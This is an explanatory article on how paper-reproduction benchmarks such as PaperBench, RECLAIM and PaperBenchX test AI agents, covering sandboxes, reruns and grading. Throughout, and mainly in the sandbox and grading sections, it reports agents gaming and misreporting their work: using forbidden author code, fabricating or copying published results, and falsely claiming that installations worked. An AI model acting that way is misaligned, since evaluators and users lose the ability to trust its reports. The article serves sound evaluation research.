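# Evaluating language models as agents that reproduce published research: scaffolds, sandboxes and run limits

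## What a paper-reproduction evaluation consists of

A paper-reproduction evaluation tests whether a language model can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. The model receives the paper, access to a computer, and limited time or computing power. It works without human help and submits its work to a grader, who measures how much of the paper the submission reproduces. Most of these evaluations use machine learning papers, whose experiments run entirely on computers.

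Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *PaperBench*, at OpenAI from 20 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning highlighted in 2024. They estimate that a human expert would need at least several days for each paper. They call the task replication because the agent has to write all of the code itself. Reproduction is broader and covers obtaining a paper's results with or without the original code.

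### The model and the apparatus around it

An agent is a language model running in a loop with a program called a scaffold (many papers call it a harness). The model only produces text, so the scaffold has to run the commands it writes. The scaffold first sends the model instructions, and the model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to run a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record of the work so far and sends the longer record back to the model, which produces the next tool call.

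Starace and colleagues gave the agent four tools: a shell for typed commands, a Python interpreter, a web browser, and a reader that opens long documents one page at a time. An agent might first use the shell to list the folder /home/paper. The shell would return a few file names, including the paper's PDF, and the agent might then open the first page of the text version.

The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container, so that a mistaken deletion or a broken installation damages nothing outside it. PaperBench's sandbox was a Docker container, a software environment that behaves much like a separate Linux computer. It had internet access and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU) for training models.

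A run is one attempt by one agent at one paper, from the first prompt to the final submission. In the main PaperBench experiment, each model made three runs per paper, so its headline score is based on about 60 runs. Every run also has a run limit, a cap on the time or computing power the agent may use. PaperBench capped each run at 12 hours of elapsed time. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead set a GPU-hour limit for each paper, up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and let the agent decide how to use those hours.

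### One run from start to finish

At the start of a PaperBench run, the sandbox contains the paper in two formats, an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify ambiguous points, and a file of instructions. Under these instructions, the agent should reproduce as many of the paper's core contributions as time allows and can earn partial credit. Experiments that appear only in an appendix are excluded. The agent is not given the authors' own code and may not use it, even if it is freely available online. It also does not see the rubric, the weighted list of requirements used for grading, so it has to work out from the paper what needs reproducing.

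The agent then reads, writes code, downloads data, trains models and fixes whatever breaks. Starace and colleagues also supplied access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, since some experiments need these services. The run ends when the 12 hours are up or the model calls a tool that ends the task. Most of the models tested in 2025 often called this tool early.

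The agent submits a code repository of at most one gigabyte. Its top level must contain a script called reproduce.sh that does everything needed to regenerate the results, from installing software to writing the final tables. The evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine, run reproduce.sh there, and keep its log and the files it writes. This clean rerun lets the grader tell regenerated results from numbers the agent wrote in by hand. A judge, another language model, then compares the code, log and output with the rubric. It marks each of the lowest-level requirements as met or not met, and the replication score is the weighted share of these requirements that are met.

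PaperBench's instructions to the agent include a toy example of the whole sequence. The imaginary paper's only finding is that a Python script counts three r's in the word "strawberry". The sample submission contains two files. One, count.py, counts the r's in a given word and writes the word and the count to a table called output.csv. The other, reproduce.sh, installs Python, runs count.py on "strawberry" and prints a line confirming that it has saved the result.

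The grader checks that the submission contains a correct script for counting the letter, that reproduce.sh executed that script, and that the output.csv from the rerun contains a 3. An agent that wrote the correct answer in a description of its work but submitted no script would get no credit. A script that wrote 3 to output.csv without counting anything would fail the check on the code, even though the output was correct.

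Real papers require many more of these checks. One of the 20 papers is about forecasting which examples a language model will get wrong after someone updates it, and its rubric has 921 lowest-level requirements. One requirement is code that generates a named model's predictions on a named test set. Another is that reproduce.sh ran the evaluation for every combination of model, dataset and training method in one of the paper's tables. A third is that the recorded scores drop when one component of the method is removed, as they did in the original paper. The 20 papers have 8,316 such requirements in total. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so a language model grades the attempts instead.

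### Rerunning, retraining and rebuilding

The work involved in a reproduction depends heavily on what the agent starts with. If the authors have released their code, data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the agent has to install the software, run it and measure the right thing. If the weights are missing, it must first train the model with the authors' code. If there is no code, it has to rebuild the method from the paper's prose and equations.

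CORE-Bench, which Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether agents can rerun the released code of papers already known to be reproducible, a task that recent models have nearly mastered. PaperBench tests rebuilding, and UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026) extends this beyond machine learning with 93 tasks in fields from antenna design to computational chemistry and robotics. In PaperBenchX, the agent gets a paper, a specification of what to reproduce, and the simulation software used in the field. RECLAIM covers all three situations with 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, in tiers called Run, Retrain and Reimplement.

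RECLAIM gives the most direct evidence on how much the starting material matters, because the same agents attempted all three tiers under the same scaffold. The best agent at each tier reproduced 41% of the Run papers, 27% of the Retrain papers and 15% of the Reimplement papers. The overall drop from Run to Reimplement is clearer than the steps between tiers. For the strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the difference between Run and Reimplement is statistically significant, but the difference between Run and Retrain is not. For each of the other three agents, the Run and Retrain rates were within nine points of each other. Each agent had one run per paper, and Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 can do. The more useful result is that agents reproduced fewer papers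 when they didn't have the code.

In RECLAIM, an automated classifier put 33% of 687 NeurIPS papers in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The remaining papers had no experiments or depended on material that outsiders could not get. An evaluation that only reruns code, or only rebuilds methods for which no code exists, would therefore leave out most of these papers.

In both PaperBench and RECLAIM's Reimplement tier, the agent has to work without the authors' code. For nearly all of PaperBench's papers that code is online, but the rules forbid the agent to use it. A model might still have seen the code in training and remember parts of it, which could affect its score. Starace and colleagues thought this unlikely to have affected the models of early 2025, since the papers were recent, but expected it to become a problem for later models. The risk is lower for the Reimplement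 papers, which were published without code.

The headline percentages of these benchmarks also measure different things. PaperBench reports average partial credit. The best agent in its main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, which means it met about a fifth of the weighted requirements on average, not that it finished a fifth of the papers. RECLAIM fixes a single result per paper in advance and checks whether the agent reached it within a tolerance. For one paper on adapting image-recognition models, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite photographs. PaperBenchX reports both kinds of figure, and they show that an agent can get a long way into a paper without recovering its result. Its best agent fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, meaning it met more than 90% of the weighted criteria, while the average partial scores of the ten agents ranged from 28% to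 59%.

### Why developers measure reproduction

Interest in these evaluations is partly practical, because published machine learning results are often hard to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162. An agent that did this work reliably would make checking the literature cheap. The RECLAIM runs cost about $12 each, or $66 per reproduction the grader confirmed.

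The other motive is safety, because an agent that can rebuild a recent result from a paper can do much of what a research engineer at an AI company does, and could speed up AI development. Starace and colleagues saw benefits in this, including faster safety work, but also a danger that new capabilities would arrive faster than anyone could assess them. They offered PaperBench as a measure for three company policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do: model autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine-learning research and development in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

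For a time, OpenAI included PaperBench among the safety tests it reported in system cards, the documents that companies usually publish when they release a model. The December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex listed PaperBench as one of four evaluations of "AI self-improvement", which OpenAI used to assess whether the model had reached the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI concluded that it had not, although the model set a new high on PaperBench among OpenAI's models.

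OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, no longer includes PaperBench among its self-improvement evaluations. The revised suite has five evaluations, with new tasks that include finding real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI said it wanted realistic, end-to-end tasks that newer models could attempt. It added that scores on one older test were close to the maximum and that another contained problems that were unsolvable under the test conditions, but it gave no reason specific to PaperBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses the same five evaluations.

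The Astra card still includes a reproduction evaluation, under biological risk. The nonprofit SecureBio tested whether agents could reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra trained without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a company cites a low score as evidence that a model lacks some dangerous ability, anything in the test setup that holds the model back will make it look safer than it is. Starace and colleagues warned that they did not regard their results as the upper limit of what the models could do, and one of their experiments supports this. They ran some of the same models on the same papers with a second scaffold, which removed the option of ending a run early and prompted the model to work one step at a time. OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet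 fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, reversing their order.

PaperBench lets whoever runs the test choose the scaffold and run limits, as long as they report what they used. The results in the GPT-5.2-Codex card, for instance, come from ten of the 20 papers and from agents that could not browse the web. Later benchmarks have taken different approaches to the scaffold. Salunkhe and colleagues put every model in the same deliberately plain one, hoping the results would then measure the model. *PaperBenchX* pairs OpenAI's models with Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, and all the others with Anthropic's Claude Code, and scores each pair as a unit. Neither approach settles how much of a reproduction score comes from the model and how much from the machine, the scaffold and the run limits.

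## The sandbox in which the agent works

In most reproduction evaluations, the sandbox is a container with its own files and installed software. Docker, the best-known container software, starts each container from an image, a saved copy of a file system. With one image, an evaluator can give every agent the same files and software at the start of every run. The container still uses the core of the host's operating system and the host's graphics drivers, so the hardware can still affect a run.

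The evaluator configures the sandbox before the first run. The operating system and processor type determine which prebuilt packages will install, and the memory, disk space and GPU determine how large an experiment the agent can run. The evaluator also decides which software is preinstalled, which access keys the agent holds, and how much of the internet it can reach. Some of these choices affect how well the agent does, and others affect whether it gets as far as running an experiment.

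### PaperBench's container

PaperBench's Docker container runs Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux. Its A10 GPU has 24 gigabytes of memory and can train small models, but it is much less powerful than the hardware used in many machine learning papers. The agent has root access (full administrative control) inside the container, so it can install system software as well as Python libraries.

The agent also receives access keys for Hugging Face and for OpenAI's models. Under PaperBench's rules, anyone who runs the benchmark should supply such keys, because the benchmark is not meant to measure whether an agent can open online accounts.

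The papers also had to suit a modest machine. Starace and colleagues left out papers that need training spread over several computers, depend on closed models such as GPT-4, or need people to collect or label data. PaperBench therefore doesn't test whether an agent can manage a large training run, which is a substantial part of the work at an AI company.

Internet access makes it easy for an agent to break the rule against using the authors' code. For each paper, Starace and colleagues wrote a blacklist containing the authors' repository and any other reproductions online. The agent may use any site not on the list. The machine learning PhDs who attempted some of the same papers as a human comparison worked under the same rule.

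Enforcement happens after the run, when a program searches the agent's logs for the blacklisted addresses and saves each match with a few surrounding lines. A person then reads each passage to decide whether the agent used the forbidden material, because an address can appear in a log for innocent reasons, such as the paper itself linking to the code. If the agent did use the material, its score for that run becomes zero.

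This happened in 10 of 646 runs, or about 1.5%, so the violations the search could catch had little effect on the published averages. The search would miss a copy of the code on an unlisted site. The 10 cases also involve models from early 2025 or before, most of which often gave up early. An agent that keeps working for 12 hours has more chances to look for help, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

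### Three other designs

RECLAIM's agents work on a shared supercomputer and have to request their own GPUs. An agent's ordinary commands run on a part of the cluster where it has no GPU. To train or test a model, it calls a separate tool that requests a session from Slurm, the program that divides a cluster among its users. The agent can look up which machines are free. It chooses how many GPUs to request and for how long, much as a university researcher would, and the time counts against its GPU-hour grant.

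The container where these commands run has compilers, Python 3.12 and CUDA (Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs). It lacks PyTorch, the library that most machine learning code depends on. The agent can read the paper's files and write to two folders, one for its work and one for evidence. The evidence folder includes logs of the agent's commands, and the agent could in principle edit these logs. Salunkhe and colleagues told the grader to treat everything in the folder as unverified and to trace each number to the command that produced it. They did not add a check for edits to the logs.

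*PaperBenchX* goes furthest in preparing the machine, with ten scientific environments that already contain the specialist software:

- Ansys HFSS simulates antennas and other radio hardware.
- Ansys Lumerical and Meep simulate light in structures such as waveguides and gratings.
- PySCF, ABACUS and Quantum ESPRESSO calculate the behaviour of electrons in molecules and solids.
- AutoDock Vina predicts how a small molecule will bind to a protein.
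- Habitat, SimplerEnv and AI2-THOR are simulated worlds for robots.

UniPat AI argues that outside machine learning the environment is part of the scientific problem. Simulators differ in how they describe a physical object, in their numerical conventions and in the signs that a calculation has converged. In one task, the agent uses Meep to reproduce resonances in a grating made of thin layers. It has to model the grating without slots and with air slots of four widths, run each simulation, and keep records showing that a finer calculation gives the same result. A mistake in modelling the grating could still produce a smooth, plausible curve that describes a different object.

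Before admitting a task, an expert writes a private solution and runs it in the prepared environment, then reruns it from a clean copy of the final container. This shows that the task can be done in that environment. Some of the software is commercial, however. UniPat AI has released 12 of the 93 tasks, but for three of them it could publish only the instructions and scoring details, not the environment, so anyone who wants to repeat those tests needs a licence.

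In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the original data and code of 54 papers. Each agent's built-in sandbox mode confined it to one folder. Settings files blocked web search, downloads of outside files and access to the rest of the computer, but the agents could install software packages. Research assistants also removed authors' names, paper titles and files of finished results from the materials, to make it harder for an agent to recognise a paper or find its answers.

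### A prepared environment or one the agent must build

An environment with the required software already installed keeps the test focused on the science, because an agent that fails over a library conflict may still have understood the paper. But researchers rarely receive a working installation along with a paper, so an agent that needs one would be of limited use for checking the literature.

The archives in the social-science study had problems that preparation hides, including references to missing packages and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed these problems in every case, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because of problems like these. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that fragile software environments may be a bigger barrier than the logic of the analysis. That seems too strong for Codex, since about a quarter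 of the answers it did produce were wrong.

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested environment setup on its own. It used 44 code repositories for AI research, all created since the start of 2024 and nearly all able to run on a GPU. Each agent started in a bare Ubuntu 22.04 container with two Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs and their drivers, but no PyTorch or CUDA toolkit. It had to install whatever the repository needed, without changing the repository's code, and report what worked. Hidden checks then tested whether the software could detect a GPU and whether the repository's training or inference program would start and run on a CPU, on one GPU and on several.

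| Agent | Runs on a CPU (29 repositories) | Detects a GPU (44) | Runs on one GPU (43) | Runs on several GPUs (32) | False claims that something worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | 59% | 80% | 44% | 34% | 4 |
| Claude Code with GLM-4.7 | 55% | 91% | 49% | 38% | 17 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 93% | 42% | 38% | 20 |
| NexAU with DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 | 55% | 93% | 49% | 34% | 14 |

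The number of repositories varies because some cannot run in every mode. The clearest result is that success falls by 35 to 51 percentage points from detecting a GPU to using it, even though the two checks cover almost the same repositories. The differences among the agents are less informative. On the test with several GPUs, for example, the best and worst agents are one repository apart.

Much of the gap comes from components that have to be compiled for a particular combination of PyTorch and CUDA. A library can appear to install correctly without them and then fail when the training program needs them. This happened with Sapiens, a repository from Meta, where two agents each spent more than ten minutes and installed almost 12 gigabytes of software, but both failed because the same library component was missing. Agents failed on other repositories because they had not installed a tool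 for recording results or had overlooked a second machine learning framework.

The agents could have found many of these problems by running the repository's main program before finishing. Wang and colleagues found that the agents often inferred success from an installation log with no errors. Codex made far fewer false claims than the others, partly because it left a field blank when it was unsure, but its environments were no better. NexAU used about 20 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as Codex, but got the same number of repositories running on several GPUs.

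These models date from 2025, so the percentages may well understate what agents can do now. Wang and colleagues also deliberately chose hard repositories, with code that depends on GPUs, custom compiled components and training across several processors. In RECLAIM, software build problems were the main cause of failure in only 24 of 400 runs, although another 31 failed before producing any number. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because RECLAIM's agents needed to get only one experiment working and could try to work around a broken package.

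Building an environment is probably also easier for an agent that writes its own code. In PaperBench, the agent can choose libraries that work together and replace any that fail to install. An agent that reruns released code has to install what the authors used, including versions that may be several years old. RECLAIM offers some support for this. MiniMax-M2.7 had the most build failures of any agent, and eight of its 11 were on papers whose authors had released everything.

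A prepared environment does not make reproduction easy. In *PaperBenchX*, where the simulators were already in place, the ten agents averaged 62% on criteria about running the software and 43% on criteria about whether the results supported the paper's claim. On one task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit for execution and 42% for validation. A prepared environment is better for measuring that kind of scientific judgement, but it removes part of the task if the evaluator wants to know whether agents can check newly published papers unaided.

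### Processor and memory limits

Unusual hardware can put agents at a disadvantage even in a well-designed container. Developers usually distribute Python packages with compiled components as wheels, which are prebuilt files for a particular type of processor. RECLAIM's cluster uses Nvidia's GH200 chips, which have an Arm main processor, while most machine learning software targets Intel and AMD processors. When a package has no wheel for Arm, the agent has to compile it from source or do without it.

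Five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight build failures on fully released papers came from packages with no Arm version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran into missing Arm versions and handled them with mixed success. On one paper, it compiled the missing package from source. When the paper's scoring program then exceeded the memory limit, the agent rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. On another paper, it used a substitute package without validating it, and the grader disqualified the result.

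The unusual processor affected five of MiniMax-M2.7's runs in the tier with everything released. That tier had 34 papers, so if all five runs had succeeded, the model's success rate there would have risen by 15 percentage points. The true effect is probably much smaller. MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced only 10 of 100 papers overall, which suggests that five more chances would have added perhaps one success. The stronger agent found a way around at least one of the gaps, so an unusual machine could widen the measured difference between two models as well as lower both scores.

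Memory limits can stop a run less visibly. When a program exceeds its container's memory limit, Linux may kill it, and the agent may see only the word "Killed". A capable agent will suspect memory and try smaller batches of data, but a weaker one may spend an hour looking for an error in correct code.

The limits vary widely even within one benchmark. Nine of the 12 public *PaperBenchX* tasks allow eight processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, while the three antenna and radio tasks allow 32 cores and 128 gigabytes. Only two of the 12 specify a GPU. The expert's solution has to finish within these limits, so they should not make a task impossible. However, an agent that chooses a less efficient method may not finish within them.

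In PaperBench, four of the human attempts used an A100, a faster GPU than the agents' A10, because A10s were in short supply. Starace and colleagues expected this to make no significant difference, because the submitted code had to run again on an A10. That is reasonable for the final result, but a faster GPU also lets a person try more ideas while working.

None of these evaluations ran the same agents on the same papers under different memory or processor limits, so their scores cannot be used to measure the effect of those limits. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but did not reproduce the paper's number. Nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on that cluster, and Salunkhe and colleagues say they cannot distinguish the agents' errors from the effects of different hardware or chance.

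### Open internet or none

One reason to give agents open internet access is that they need packages, datasets and trained models, and an evaluator cannot easily predict which ones. In PaperBench, each agent designs its own reproduction, so one may want a library that another never uses. Open access is also closer to how researchers work, since they usually search online for unfamiliar error messages.

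The argument against web access is that the answers are often online too. For a benchmark that tests rebuilding, the authors' repository is close to a complete solution, and a blacklist covers only the copies that somebody has found. A paper may also have no public reimplementation when one model is tested but several by the time the next one is, which would give the later model an advantage unless the evaluator kept the blacklist up to date.

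The designs in use fall between full network access and none. RECLAIM gives the agent links to whatever the authors released and lets it fetch any address it knows or can work out, but the only search it provides is of software documentation. The social-science study lets the agent install packages and blocks all other network access. In *PaperBenchX*, the network is off when the evaluators rerun a submission, so the submission has to work with the supplied environment and its own files.

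Blocking web access does not always stop an agent from getting answers without reproducing the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested their agents on 28 social-science papers from CORE-Bench. With the papers' titles and authors visible, Claude Code and Codex both answered every question correctly. After the researchers removed the identifying details, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. They conclude that the agents had been retrieving or inferring some answers instead of reproducing them. If web search was off, as it was in their main experiment, any retrieved answers must have come from memory.

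Part of the drop may have another cause. After the details were removed, the share of questions on which Codex produced no answer rose from zero to 16.7%. The removal may have taken away information that helped Codex run the code, or broken something in the scripts. The result is still a good reason to doubt the perfect scores, but the size of the drop is not a reliable measure of how much Codex relied on memorised answers.

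Agents can also copy answers from the paper if it is in the sandbox. Ten of the questions in the social-science study could not be answered because the data were missing, and the correct response was to say so. Claude Code and Codex both did this every time when they had only the code and data. When the researchers added the paper to the folder, accuracy on these questions fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the published number. In RECLAIM, nine of the 400 runs failed mainly because the agent reported a number that came with the authors' files.

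An agent that has to rebuild a paper's method needs the paper, which usually includes the results it is meant to reproduce, so every such evaluation has to check how the agent obtained its numbers, whatever the network settings. Restricting web access is most justified when the agent must rebuild a method whose code is public. A sandbox that could reach only package, dataset and model servers would provide most of what an honest attempt needs and block the easiest route to the authors' code. Some of those servers also host research code, so the evaluator would still have to search the logs. When the agent already has the authors' code and only has to run it, open web access gives it less of an unfair advantage, and blocking access mainly removes help with installation errors.

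## The clean rerun and the grading

By the end of a run, the agent's folder usually holds tables of scores, plots and a written summary. PaperBench and *PaperBenchX* give no credit for the results in these files unless the clean rerun produces them again.

Agents often misreport their results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an evaluation whose developers found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none passed verification.

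*Beyond fabrication* separates fabricated numbers, which no experiment produced, from misattributed numbers, which are real but belong to a different experiment, metric or run. A rerun exposes many fabricated numbers because no working code produces them. But it may reproduce a misattributed number, so the grader also has to check that the script ran the right experiment.

Even an honest agent can produce a genuine table that nobody could regenerate from its submission. The agent may have edited its code after saving the table, or relied on a package that it installed by hand and forgot to list.

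### PaperBench's rerun

Before running reproduce.sh on the fresh machine, Starace and colleagues delete any files the agent did not commit to its repository. They save the script's output in reproduce.log.

When the judge checks results, the only data files it receives are those modified after reproduce.sh started. Suppose an agent trained a model during its run and committed a table showing 91% accuracy. If reproduce.sh installs some packages and then stops, the table keeps its old timestamp and gets no credit, even if the 91% was real. A script could still copy stored numbers into a new file, so the judge also reads reproduce.sh.

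The agents' instructions allowed the script up to seven days to run, but Starace and colleagues capped it at 12 hours in the experiments. Every script finished within that limit, in 5.5 minutes on average.

The shorter cap therefore did not lower the published scores. The average runtime of 5.5 minutes is very little for the experiments in a machine learning paper, so many of the scripts probably ran small versions of the experiments or stopped at an error. A more capable agent might follow the instructions literally and write a script that trains for two days, and it would then lose the results under a 12-hour cap. The agent also could not test the whole script beforehand, since its own run lasts only 12 hours.

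A version of Starace and colleagues' benchmark built for Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, uses separate commands to run the agent and score its submissions, and saves the submissions in between. An evaluator can therefore regrade old submissions with a better judge without rerunning the agent.

### What the judge checks

Starace and colleagues arrange each rubric as a tree and call its lowest-level requirements leaves. A code development leaf is met if the source code appears to implement something correctly. An execution leaf is met if a particular step ran successfully as part of reproduce.sh. A result match leaf is met if the rerun's output agrees with a particular result in the paper.

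The judge sees different files for each:

| Material | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| reproduce.sh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| reproduce.log | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files from the rerun | No | No | Yes |

A submission without reproduce.sh scores zero on all its execution and result match leaves, but it can still earn credit for its code.

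Replication means matching a paper's results, but the rubric also includes leaves that give partial credit for progress. With result match leaves alone, an agent that implemented the whole method and made one mistake in the last step might score the same as an agent that did nothing. Starace and colleagues also rejected a rubric made up only of code development leaves, because nobody can reliably tell whether complex code is correct without running it.

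The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 3,674 code development leaves, 4,076 execution leaves and only 566 result match leaves. An agent can therefore earn a respectable score without reproducing any finding. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on code development and less than 2% on each of the other types.

The judge does not see the source code when it grades a result match leaf, so it could miss a Python file with the paper's numbers typed into it. That file should still fail the related code development leaf, which limits how much an agent could gain. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out loopholes in the evaluation and suggest testing judges on submissions designed to fool them.

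### From leaves to a replication score

A leaf scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if it does not. Every item above the leaves takes the weighted mean of the items directly below it. If those items have scores S₁ to Sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, then:

S(parent) = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The calculation works upwards from the leaves, and the score at the top of the tree is the replication score. Here is a made-up rubric with two branches:

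- The method has been implemented (weight 2)
  - The model's architecture is correct (weight 3): met
  - The training objective is correct (weight 1): not met
- The main experiment has been reproduced (weight 3)
  - The evaluation code is correct (weight 1): met
  - The evaluation ran during the rerun (weight 1): met
  - The accuracy matches the paper's (weight 2): not met

The method branch scores 3/4, or 0.75, and the experiment branch scores 2/4, or 0.5. The replication score is (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6, or 60%. This agent failed to reproduce the paper's accuracy, and its training objective is wrong.

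A leaf's share of the final score is the product of its shares at each level. For the accuracy leaf, this is 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, so a matching accuracy would have raised the score from 60% to 90%.

Weights are relative only to other items under the same parent, so a branch does not gain influence by having more leaves. The rubrics differ greatly in detail. One paper, on neural networks that solve physics equations, has 1,815 of the 4,076 execution leaves, but it still counts for one twentieth of the benchmark's headline score because that score is a simple average over papers.

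The weights reflect how important each item is to the paper, not how hard it is to achieve. Starace and colleagues set them with help from the papers' authors, but acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. A score of 60% therefore has no exact meaning outside its rubric. Comparisons between agents on the same papers are safer, although different weights could still change which agent scores higher.

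### How accurate the judge is

The judge grades one leaf at a time. Its prompt contains the paper, the authors' clarifications, nearby items from the rubric and the relevant files. If the files are too long to read at once, the judge ranks them by relevance and reads up to ten. It writes down what a correct submission should contain, compares this with the files, and gives a score of 0 or 1 with its reasons.

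Starace and colleagues tested this procedure on partial replications of five papers that people had already graded by hand. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed. Recall is the share of the humans' passes that the judge found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

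Suppose the human graders pass 100 leaves and the judge passes 90, including 80 that the humans passed. Precision is 80/90 (0.89), recall is 80/100 (0.80), and F1 is 0.84. A judge that passed every leaf would have perfect recall, but its low precision would lower its F1.

The models they tried as judges differed widely in accuracy and cost:

| Judge | Cost per submission | F1, all leaves | Code development | Execution | Result match |
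|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because it was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. The paper estimates that an expert would need 12 hours and cost $1,200 to do the same grading. It also tests merging the lower levels of a rubric so that the judge grades whole branches at once. On one submission this cut the cost by a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, but it worked badly in some other cases.

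An F1 of 0.83 is good enough to separate agents whose scores are far apart. A replication score averages over many leaves, so occasional mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. But a consistently lenient judge would raise every score, and F1 does not show whether a judge's mistakes tend to be lenient or harsh.

The judge is also least accurate on code development leaves, where agents earned most of their credit. It has to decide whether code is correct only by reading it, while grading a result match leaf often requires only comparing numbers. The submissions in the test may also have been easier to grade, since some were modified versions of the authors' own code and probably met far more requirements than a typical agent's attempt. When an agent has met almost no execution leaves, a few false passes can make up much of its execution score.

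These figures are for models from early 2025, and newer models are probably better judges. But if an evaluator changes the judge between two tests, part of any change in the scores may come from the grading.

### Grading code without running it

A full PaperBench evaluation is expensive, so Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the code development leaves. The agent doesn't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per submission. Starace and colleagues expected that runs could be half as long, since the agents would not have to carry out the experiments.

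With the second scaffold, which prevented early endings, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. The higher score is unsurprising, because Code-Dev leaves out the parts that agents found hardest. The weak correlation between scores on the two versions (r = 0.48) is a bigger problem. Differences in Code-Dev scores account for only about 23% of the variation in full scores (r² = 0.23).

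Code-Dev scores correlate only weakly with full scores, even though the full score includes the code development leaves. Some of the weakness may be due to chance, since scores on the same paper varied considerably between runs. But an agent can also write plausible code for every component and never get the components to work together. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a rough preliminary test. The correlation comes from o1 alone, so it doesn't show how well Code-Dev would rank different models.

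### Partial and full reproduction in PaperBenchX

The rerun in *PaperBenchX* is stricter. The evaluators delete all generated files, restore only the submitted package in a refreshed container, and run reproduce.sh with the network off. They then freeze the new output, and only that output counts as evidence. The rerun must produce a convergence record for any simulation the agent reports as converged, and both the raw data and the analysis for any measurement it reports. The agent's written report can help the grader find evidence but cannot replace a missing file.

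These reruns can take much longer than PaperBench's. In the task on the thin-layer grating, the agent has seven hours to work, and the evaluators allow up to six more hours for the rerun and review.

Programs check file formats, units and numerical tolerances. GPT-5.6 Sol grades the criteria that need scientific judgement, and can compare the output with an expert's reference results. UniPat AI tested the grading system on deliberately flawed submissions, such as ones with incomplete simulator logs or results copied from one variant to another. It did not publish a measure of agreement with human graders comparable to PaperBench's 0.83. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the ten models under test, and OpenAI makes both it and the top-ranked GPT-6 Astra. Any bias towards OpenAI's models could affect which model ranks first, because GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by less than one point.

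The score for a task is again a weighted sum, although here a leaf can earn a fraction of a point:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

In this formula, s is a leaf's score and w is its share of the whole rubric, so the weights add up to one. GPT-6 Astra averaged an R of 59.08%, but passed the 0.9 threshold for full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 tasks, or 13.98%.

The two figures are compatible because the average includes partly finished tasks, while the full rate counts only tasks that scored above 0.9. If GPT-6 Astra scored between 90% and 100% on the 13 tasks it completed, it must have averaged between 52% and 54% on the other 80.

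GPT-6 Astra averaged 72.72% on modeling (setting up the scientific problem) and 69.35% on execution (running the software properly), but only 52.76% on validation (analysing the output and supporting the paper's claim).

GPT-6 Astra's overall average is closer to its validation score than to its modeling or execution score, which suggests that validation carries more than half of the weight in a typical task. If validation carries 60%, an agent with perfect modeling and execution would need more than 83% on validation to pass the 0.9 threshold, far above GPT-6 Astra's validation average.

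The results for all ten agents fit this explanation. They made 930 attempts, and 304 of these scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution. Those 304 attempts had an average validation score of 58%, and only 53 of them counted as full reproductions. For 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction.

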